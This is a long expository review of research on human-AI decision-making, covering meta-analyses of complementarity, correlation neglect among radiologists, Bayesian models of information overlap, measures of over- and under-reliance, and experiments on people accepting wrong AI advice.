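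The table also exaggerates the contrast because its benchmark changes. It compares people working with AI to the person alone when the person is stronger, and to the AI alone when the AI is stronger. People with AI did better than people alone in both groups of experiments, by about 0.46 when the person was stronger and 0.74 when the AI was.

The finding for creative tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 results, and its confidence interval includes zero, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. In more than 95 percent of the experiments, however, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether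 this works. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

### The update on generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older kinds that classify or predict. The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, repeating this as new work appears. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

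The findings barely changed. People with AI advice did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, people with AI advice did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Excluding eight outlier experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. More than nine-tenths of the results can't be used to determine whether complementarity occurred, because the AI was never tested by itself.

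One encouraging finding from 2024 did not clearly reappear. In the experiments that measured the AI alone, people gained a lot from the AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. Dividing the work was more promising. It was associated with larger gains over people alone and with better results relative to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the findings as ideas for experiments.

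They also did only limited checks on the agents' work. They reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and then an agent built on another company's model checked further samples. This second agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring about these figures, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The researchers found no significant sign of this pattern in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

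### Did people have a chance to learn?

Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right has little basis for deciding when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the 2024 average is too pessimistic for this reason. They re-examined the 74 studies and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

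They then compared the results with and without feedback. The average *g* compared with the better party was 0.30 where people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, and −0.31 where they received explanations without feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true.

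The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval around 0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. The estimate comes from 24 results in only four studies, including *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Everyone in that experiment got feedback, while explanations were assigned at random and did not improve accuracy. The AI was also matched to the participants' ability, which alone could explain the good results. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding the factors from the 2024 review one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But this can't rule out every difference between the studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback.

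Berger and colleagues found some direct evidence of learning. In three studies with data on each decision, participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. Most studies report one average over all their trials, which would hide this learning. An average over the later trials would be fairer to people who were still learning to use the AI at the start. However, feedback is easier to provide in an experiment than at work.

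### Is the better party a fair benchmark?

Researchers usually decide whether the person or the AI was better using the same data they use to judge the team, which inflates the score the team has to beat. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time in the long run, and a researcher tests both on 50 cases. If their errors are independent, one will usually score higher by luck, and the higher score will average about 83 percent. A team that is also right 80 percent of the time would seem to be about 3 points worse, on average, than the better of the two.

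Some experiments in the 2024 review used as few as 15 images, so this bias could matter. But it shrinks as the number of cases grows and almost disappears when one party performs much better than the other. It therefore can't explain much of the loss in experiments where the AI was clearly stronger.

Averaging over people can create the opposite bias. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, point out that a group can beat both benchmarks even if no individual does. Suppose half the participants score 60 alone, half score 80, and the AI scores 70. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average with advice is 75, which is 5 points above both the AI and the average person alone. Yet nobody has beaten both the AI and their own solo score. A hospital could get the same result by replacing its weaker scan readers with the AI.

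Another objection is that many experiments don't tell participants enough to decide well. Suppose an AI correctly identifies 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of on-time flights. When it predicts a delay, it will be right 31 percent of the time if one flight in ten is late, but 80 percent of the time if half are. A participant who knows the AI's accuracy but not how common delays are can't tell whether to act on its warning, however well they reason. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so in only some conditions.

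Berger and colleagues cite this as another reason to doubt the pessimistic verdict. It does undermine claims that people are biased or rely on AI irrationally. But Hullman and colleagues accept that such an experiment can still show whether advice made people more or less accurate. A team that scored lower than the AI alone was still less accurate, whether the cause was poor reasoning or poor instructions.

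People may also have all the information they need and still add little if the AI already has the same information. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI's value to someone depends on what it adds to what they already know, not on its accuracy alone. The same holds for a person's value to an AI. Correlation neglect, or counting shared evidence twice, is a separate problem.

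*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much useful information people's decisions contain, as a share of the most anyone could have used. In one task, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent and people's unaided decisions about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only 30 percent. These participants had less to contribute than the AI, but they also left more than half of the AI's information unused, so a lack of potential can't fully explain results like this.

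### Conversations with a language model

In many of the experiments so far, the AI gave fixed advice that people could only accept or reject. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who could instead discuss multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent.

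Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. On average, both kinds of team were more accurate than their better member alone. The gain from Llama is striking because Llama was far less accurate than the people it advised.

Some participants had answered each question themselves before consulting the model, so Riedl and Weidmann could test how well they chose between the two answers. In 1,395 cases, only one of the two was right. For these cases, they added the share of right first answers that people kept to the share of the model's right answers that people adopted. Someone who kept 70 percent of their answers, whether or not they were right, would keep 70 percent of the right ones and adopt 30 percent of the model's right ones, for a total of 1. The actual total was 1.47, so people had some ability to tell which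 answer was right.

People also improved on questions that the model alone answered correctly 50 percent of the time or less. Riedl and Weidmann counted these questions as unsolvable for the model, and they take the improvement as a sign that the conversation did more than pass on the model's answers. But a model that is right 40 percent of the time could still have given some people the answer. Both models date from 2024, and a newer model that answered nearly all of these questions correctly would leave people much less to add.

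### Ordering stock and checking research

Baek and colleagues found complementarity in a task with many successive decisions. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of three products in a computer game. Each period, they decided how much to order, knowing that unsold stock would cost money and running out would lose sales. A standard formula recommended an order every time. Depending on the version, participants saw only this recommendation, also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, or let the model place the orders and gave it guidance every four periods. The scores below measure profit, so higher is better.

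| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| The language model, using the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person, using the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person, using both recommendations | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance | 0.464 |

People with recommendations from both the model and the formula did about 10 percent better than the model or people without it, whichever did better. The people without the model still had the formula's help, which, if anything, made them harder to beat.

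Participants helped mainly by catching things the model sometimes missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as incoming stock. The model sometimes followed the formula anyway, while participants ordered more. They also adjusted blazer orders for the season, ordering less in summer and more towards autumn.

Baek and colleagues then asked whether individuals benefited or only the average did. For each product, they compared the scores of people using the model with either the model's score or the score of someone without it, whichever was better. The average gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

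They also estimated the smallest share of people who must have benefited. If 80 percent of benchmark scores fall below some level and only 20 percent of the scores with the model do, at least 60 percent of people must have moved above that level with the model's help. The estimates for the three products were 60, 30 and 36 percent. But with about 20 people in each group, chance alone tends to push such estimates above zero, so the two lower figures are weak evidence.

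Several features of the game made success more likely. The model and the participants scored similarly when working alone. An order is a number, so a person can adjust the model's suggestion rather than just accept or reject it. Participants also saw the model's reasoning and the actual demand after each order, the combination of explanations and feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered.

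In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, published in June 2026, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team tried to reproduce the published results of social science studies, find errors in the code and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

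Teams without AI reproduced the results 94 percent of the time, teams with an AI assistant 91 percent, and AI-led teams 37 percent. The difference between the first two rates could easily be due to chance, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. In the earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the teams with an assistant found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams, but fewer than the teams without AI.

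The experiment had no group in which ChatGPT worked entirely alone, but this doesn't affect the main conclusion, because a team that can't outperform people alone can't outperform the better of the person and the AI. The result also runs against the pattern in the 2024 review, where people usually gained from an AI weaker than themselves. The researchers succeeded in reproducing results 94 percent of the time, which left almost no room to improve at that task, but this can't explain why those with an assistant found fewer major errors.

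Brodeur and colleagues released the working paper in January 2025, so they tested versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier. They describe the 37 percent as a lower bound on what AI can do, and it is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

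## How can a better AI make a person's decisions worse?

AI advice usually makes people more accurate than they would be alone, but it can also make them less accurate. They may accept wrong advice. Less obviously, they may show correlation neglect, which means treating two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. This error can do harm even when the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

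Suppose a radiologist measures the width of a tumour, and her errors average zero with a variance of 1. A program gives a second measurement, but it has learned to imitate her so closely that its figure is just her reading plus random noise with variance *n*. The program's errors then have a variance of 1 + *n*, and she should ignore its figure because it adds no information to her reading.

Now suppose she thinks the program's errors are unrelated to hers. The standard way to combine independent measurements is to weight each by one divided by its error variance. Her own reading gets 1 and the program's gets 1/(1 + *n*), so the program's share of the total is 1/(2 + *n*). Her original error stays in the result at full size, because both measurements contain it, and she has added some of the program's noise. The error variance of her final estimate is:

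1 + *n* / (2 + *n*)²

| Noise (*n*) | Program's error variance | Weight she gives the program | Variance she expects | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8% | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reducing the noise from 10 to 2 makes the program much more accurate but makes her final estimate worse, because she now gives the program three times as much weight. Her estimate is worst at *n* = 2. As the noise falls further, less of it reaches her estimate, and a program that copies her reading perfectly doesn't make her estimate any worse. But she would wrongly think she had halved her error variance, and might skip a scan that she would otherwise have ordered.

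A program whose errors were independent of hers would be far more useful, even if it were less accurate. With an error variance of 4, it would reduce her error variance from 1 to 0.80.

### What the AI adds and what the person loses

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, published in February 2026 by researchers mostly at MIT, separates these two effects. The marginal value of the AI's information is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from adding it to what the person already knows. The behavioural penalty is the loss from the person combining the two imperfectly. For squared error and some related measures, the person's gain from the AI is exactly the marginal value minus the penalty. At *n* = 2, the imitating program has a marginal value of 0 and a penalty of 0.125, while the independent program has a marginal value of 0.20 and no penalty.

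An AI's marginal value can also exceed its value alone. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5 percent. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83 percent. If treatment is justified at 83 percent but not at 6.5 percent, the doctor and the AI can change treatment decisions only when their assessments are combined.

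The framework treats evidence as a pool of small, equally informative pieces, and the person and the AI each have some of them. Information overlap is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has, so it measures how much the AI repeats what the person knows. The imitating program has an overlap of 100 percent, and at *n* = 2 it is equivalent to a program that has seen a third of the radiologist's evidence and nothing else.

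The framework then compares three ways of estimating a quantity: the person alone, the AI alone, and a person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap. The best choice depends on the overlap and how much evidence the AI has. The table gives the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's and assumes that general background knowledge is worth as much as the person's own evidence.

| Information overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
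|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50 percent, most of the AI's evidence is new to the person, and this new evidence helps more than double counting the shared evidence hurts, however weak the AI is. The person and AI together therefore do better than either would alone (complementarity), until the AI becomes strong enough to do better by itself than the two together, which the framework calls automation.

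At 60 percent overlap, a weak AI causes impairment, meaning the person would do better without it. A stronger AI adds enough new evidence to make up for the double counting, so complementarity is possible until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. At 80 percent, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI gets stronger. The cut-off for this direct switch is 75 percent under the table's assumptions, and higher when the person's evidence is worth more than the background knowledge.

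At 80 percent overlap, as the AI becomes more capable, the harm to performance grows until the AI has about 46 percent as much evidence as the person, and then shrinks. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), MIT's press release about the later of the group's two papers, says that performance suffers more if the AI is more capable, which is true only up to a point.

### Does automation always win in the end?

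Under this framework, automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This conclusion depends on people continuing to make the same mistake, because a perfect reasoner using the AI would always be at least as accurate as the AI alone.

It also requires that the AI's evidence overlap somewhat with the person's, and that this overlap stay about the same as the AI improves. The second condition follows from the framework's assumption that each new generation of AI draws more pieces of evidence at random from a fixed pool. If the radiologist already has 40 percent of that pool, about 40 percent of what the AI draws will be familiar to her. The assumption would fail if a new kind of sensor changed the pool, or if an AI were trained specifically to supply what people miss, since its choice of evidence would then be far from random.

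A less discussed condition is that the AI must be able to obtain enough evidence to reach the threshold, which the framework's assumptions do not guarantee. Suppose a program can obtain at most 1.5 times as much evidence as the radiologist, including 60 percent of hers. The other 40 percent of hers comes from examining the patient, which the program can't do. The overlap is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40 percent of the program's evidence, so automation is better only if the program has more than 1.71 times her evidence. The program can't obtain that much, so she remains useful even though she double counts. The prediction of inevitable automation is therefore much stronger for tasks where the AI can see everything the person sees.

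### Why too little trust can help

The radiologist in the first example would do less harm if she were sceptical of the program. If she halved the weight she gave it at *n* = 2, her error variance would be 1.03 instead of 1.125. She would still be wrong about the overlap, but less of the noise would enter her estimate. The same scepticism would make her less accurate with the independent program, raising her error variance from 0.80 to 0.85.

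Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the framework to yes-or-no questions and include this kind of discount. The paper is by the same six researchers and came out in November. They express each party's evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Someone who ignores the overlap multiplies the AI's log-odds by a number representing their trust and adds the result to their own. Trust of 1 means taking the AI's probability at face value. (Trust here is a weight that researchers infer from decisions, which is closer to what this subject usually calls reliance.)

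When yes and no are equally likely at the start, the AI can make such a person less accurate only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half their trust, which is 50 percent at full trust and 75 percent at half trust. But a person who trusts the AI less also makes poorer use of a strong one. At 50 percent overlap and full trust, using the AI alone becomes the best choice once it has 1.62 times the person's evidence. At half trust, 1.41 times is enough. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task.

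The model also suggests that double counting alone lowers accuracy only slightly. By its formula, a person who is 80 percent accurate and fully trusts the AI would fall to 78.6 percent in the worst case, when the AI has a third of the person's evidence and nothing new. A larger drop would require excessive trust or some other mistake as well.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to a set of experiments called ChatBench. These experiments used the same AI models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B) and the same subjects as the data Riedl and Weidmann analysed, so the two analyses are probably not independent. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 cases from 315 people, who in each case answered alone and then consulted an AI that gave a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. They estimated that people gave the AI's information only 28.5 percent of the weight it deserved, or 25 percent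 by a second method.

That estimate is hard to take literally. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over about 50 attempts, but participants never saw that number, so they could hardly have given it full weight. The researchers also had to set an arbitrary limit on extreme values, and varying it moved the estimate between 22 and 37 percent.

In a more practical test, Kong and colleagues took cases where the person and the AI disagreed and replaced the person's choice with a statistical rule based on the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, people chose the AI's answer in 70 percent of disagreements. The rule chose it in 92 percent, which raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people, possibly because people could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't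 use. So people trusted GPT-4o too little, but the test gave no sign that trusting Llama more would have helped.

Kong and colleagues place GPT-4o in the automation range because its answers were right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for people using it. But GPT-4o gave those answers in conversations with participants, and the analysis left out the nearly one-quarter of cases in which it gave no definite answer. People using GPT-4o did better than the 71 percent that Riedl and Weidmann report for GPT-4o alone. Whether it should have replaced these people depends on which figure is the right benchmark.

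ChatBench is also a poor test of double counting. The researchers' preferred method puts the overlap at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. Their other method gives 48 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for Llama, which reverses the order of the two models. At the level of trust they estimated, the AI would do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 86 percent. The researchers could rule out that people ignored the overlap completely, but they couldn't determine how much of it people noticed.

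### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The main evidence of double counting by professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2023 and last revised in August 2026. In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. For each patient, radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity, where something such as fluid or pus shows up in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

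Radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 example predictions before they began.

The researchers used three versions of the experiment, because seeing the same patient twice is useful for studying how someone changes their mind but might also affect the second answer:

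- 159 radiologists judged 15 different patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Agarwal and colleagues determined the correct answers by averaging the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the average was above 50 percent.

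The AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a condition. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments scored 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' probability estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. It also made them about 4 percent slower. Seeing the patient's history reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent.

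The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

### Why uncertain predictions did harm

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain these losses, because someone who responds too weakly but in the right direction still gains something from each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how radiologists revised their probabilities. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence 26 percent of its proper weight and their own evidence 88 percent, and treated the two as independent.

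Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition and, for one patient, a radiologist puts the probability at 40 percent and the AI puts it at 30 percent. Both estimates may be based on the same faint shadow, in which case the right answer could be somewhere near 35 percent. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so if the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she will count it in favour of the condition. If she gave both judgments full weight, she would go from 40 to 72 percent, even though both estimates were below 50 percent. With the weights estimated in the study, she would go to about 50 percent, because her low trust in the AI protects her from most of the error.

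The real radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their probabilities on average, although the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them. According to the model, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would adjust in the wrong direction in 23 percent of cases. In those cases, the AI's help increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25 percent of cases where such a radiologist would adjust in the right direction and not too far, it reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where the adjustment could go too far, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they are, these effects nearly cancel, which fits the lack of overall improvement.

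The experiment directly showed that uncertain AI predictions did harm, but the double-counting explanation is less certain. The researchers did not preregister the comparison of models behind it, and that comparison assumes that radiologists' reported probabilities capture whatever they and the AI both saw in the image. Radiologists could also have misread what a 30 percent prediction means in a way that looks like double counting.

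Treating the specialists' verdict as the correct answer is another weakness, as it was in the X-ray test by Alur and colleagues, because the AI would be marked wrong when it avoided a mistake that radiologists tend to share. The measured benefit of seeing the patient's history may also come partly from closer agreement with the specialists, who had seen the same history. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, but those standards all relied on radiologists' opinions.

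They conclude that hospitals should mostly assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, even if missing a case were extremely harmful, their best policy would involve a radiologist in only 51 percent of cases, usually without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, most cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help. The policy is therefore specific to these radiologists and this AI, which dates from 2019 and could not read the patient's history. An AI that could read it might be more accurate, but it would also rely on more of the same evidence as the radiologist.

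Despite the average result, 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) as finding that those with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. Experience with an AI also changes how people use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30 percent of the blood clots in the lung that an AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have become better at judging when the AI is right, or they may simply have come to trust it more. In Kong and colleagues' model, people who trust an AI more without becoming more aware of the overlap make better use of a strong AI, but they also let a weak one do more harm.

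## Why do people accept wrong advice, and what reduces it?

To tell whether people are judging an AI's advice well or simply trusting it, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without the advice. Asking them how much they trust the AI doesn't show this, because trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Researchers therefore usually have people answer a question, see the advice and answer again. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 worked this way.

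Suppose the radiologist reads the 100 scans of World A, where she is right on 80 and the program on 85, and then revises her answers after seeing the program's:

| Her first answer | Program's advice | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |

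She ends up right on 86 scans. The simplest measures count all the advice she received, and they make her look far too trusting. The program was wrong on 15 scans and she finished with its answer on 7 of them, so her over-reliance (following wrong advice) is 47 percent. It was right on 85 and she rejected its answer on 7, so her under-reliance (rejecting right advice) is 8 percent.

But on three of those seven scans the program's wrong answer was also her own first answer, and on 68 scans she had already given the right answer before the program did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice are the same. Newer measures, whose formulas are in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), use only the disagreements. When the radiologist was right and the program wrong, she gave up her answer on 4 of 12 scans, or 33 percent.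 When she was wrong and the program right, she kept her answer on 7 of 17, or 41 percent. By these figures, rejecting right advice is the bigger problem. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the older measures and ten used the newer ones, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not be comparable.

The before-and-after design also changes what it measures, since people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) chose the design in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* partly because paid online participants have little stake in a task, and showing them the advice with the question can produce artificially high over-reliance. But people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page haven't answered first either, so for uses like that the design probably makes people look more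 careful than they are.

### Following advice often is not the same as over-relying

If the radiologist has no idea who is right when she and the program disagree, her best policy is to follow the program every time. This makes her right on 85 scans instead of 80, even though she accepts all of its wrong advice, an over-reliance of 100 percent.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of over-reliance, accepting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have gained by following it more. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results find that most errors came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people over-relied. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the share of disagreements in which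 the person chooses the AI's answer. People over-rely if this share is higher than that of an ideal reasoner with the same information, and under-rely if it is lower.

They then divide the shortfall into two parts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the ideal here is the perfect chooser, who gets 97 scans right. This chooser would side with the program in 17 of the 29 disagreements. The radiologist sided with it in 14 (4 plus 10), so she relied on it slightly too little. If she had picked the best possible 14, the program would have been right in all of them. She would have kept her own answer in the other 15 and been wrong in 3, for a total of 94 scans right.

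The three scans between 97 and 94 are her reliance loss, from following the program too rarely. The eight scans between 94 and her actual 86 are her discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by what an ideal reasoner could gain over the better party, here 12 scans, which gives 25 and 67 percent.

The two losses need different remedies. This radiologist already followed the program too little, and a general warning that it makes mistakes would have made her follow it even less. To reduce the larger loss, she needs help recognising which of its answers are wrong.

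Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis assumes an ideal reasoner who has already learned from the experiment's data how each question turns out, which exaggerates what real people could have achieved. A more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

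### Film trivia and "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice don't measure how often people decline to answer a question, though declining is sometimes the best response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. Some participants also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong. The table shows how often people declined when no money was at stake.

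| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded earlier | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, and people rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

Without money at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, access to the AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

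This loss of accuracy can't be used to estimate the loss in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, about details that people rarely describe online. They also tested some leading 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, and all of them got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing how bad it was. If chatbots had usually answered their questions correctly in the past, the participants had good reason to prefer the AI's answer to "I don't know".

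The second experiment supports this reading. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense whenever they thought they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. In this group, people with the AI had an average confidence of about 74. If they really were that confident, it was reasonable for them to answer, and their mistake was being too confident.

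The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse than the fall in "I don't know" responses, because some participants must have accepted the AI's wrong answer on questions they would otherwise have got right. "I don't know" earns no credit, so replacing it with a wrong answer would have left accuracy unchanged.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduce the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the first of their three main experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the intuitive wrong answer to the others.

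People without the AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who could consult it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent.

The 80 percent figure overstates the damage, for the same reason that the radiologist's 47 percent did. People consulted the AI on 53 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 80 percent of those, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42 percent of these puzzles. But their accuracy on them fell by only 14 points. Roughly two-thirds of the time that people accepted wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway, as one would expect when the AI recommends the mistake people most naturally make.

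Access to the AI helped a little overall. On average across the puzzles with right and wrong advice, people with the AI solved about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for people without it, although the AI was right only about half the time. More worryingly, confidence rose from 65 to 77 percent with access to the AI and did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. They also propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they consider it as influential as the other two. The experiments don't test this larger claim. None included a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger.

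### Why people don't check

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. They asked people which of four exits led out of a maze and gave them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. When the AI gave only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which fits the theory because larger mazes take longer to check.

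Shaw and Nave's second experiment fits less well with the idea that people accept wrong advice because checking it is hard. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle makes checking harder, so it should have made people accept wrong advice more often. They accepted it 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without. Perhaps most of the people who consulted the AI didn't check its answers even when they had time.

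Fluent, confident wording may also persuade people that an answer is right. In one experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies, so people evidently respond to the text, at least when it has a visible flaw. Marcoccia and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish the effect of fluency from general trust in AI, or from a feeling that it is safer to commit to an answer when one is available.

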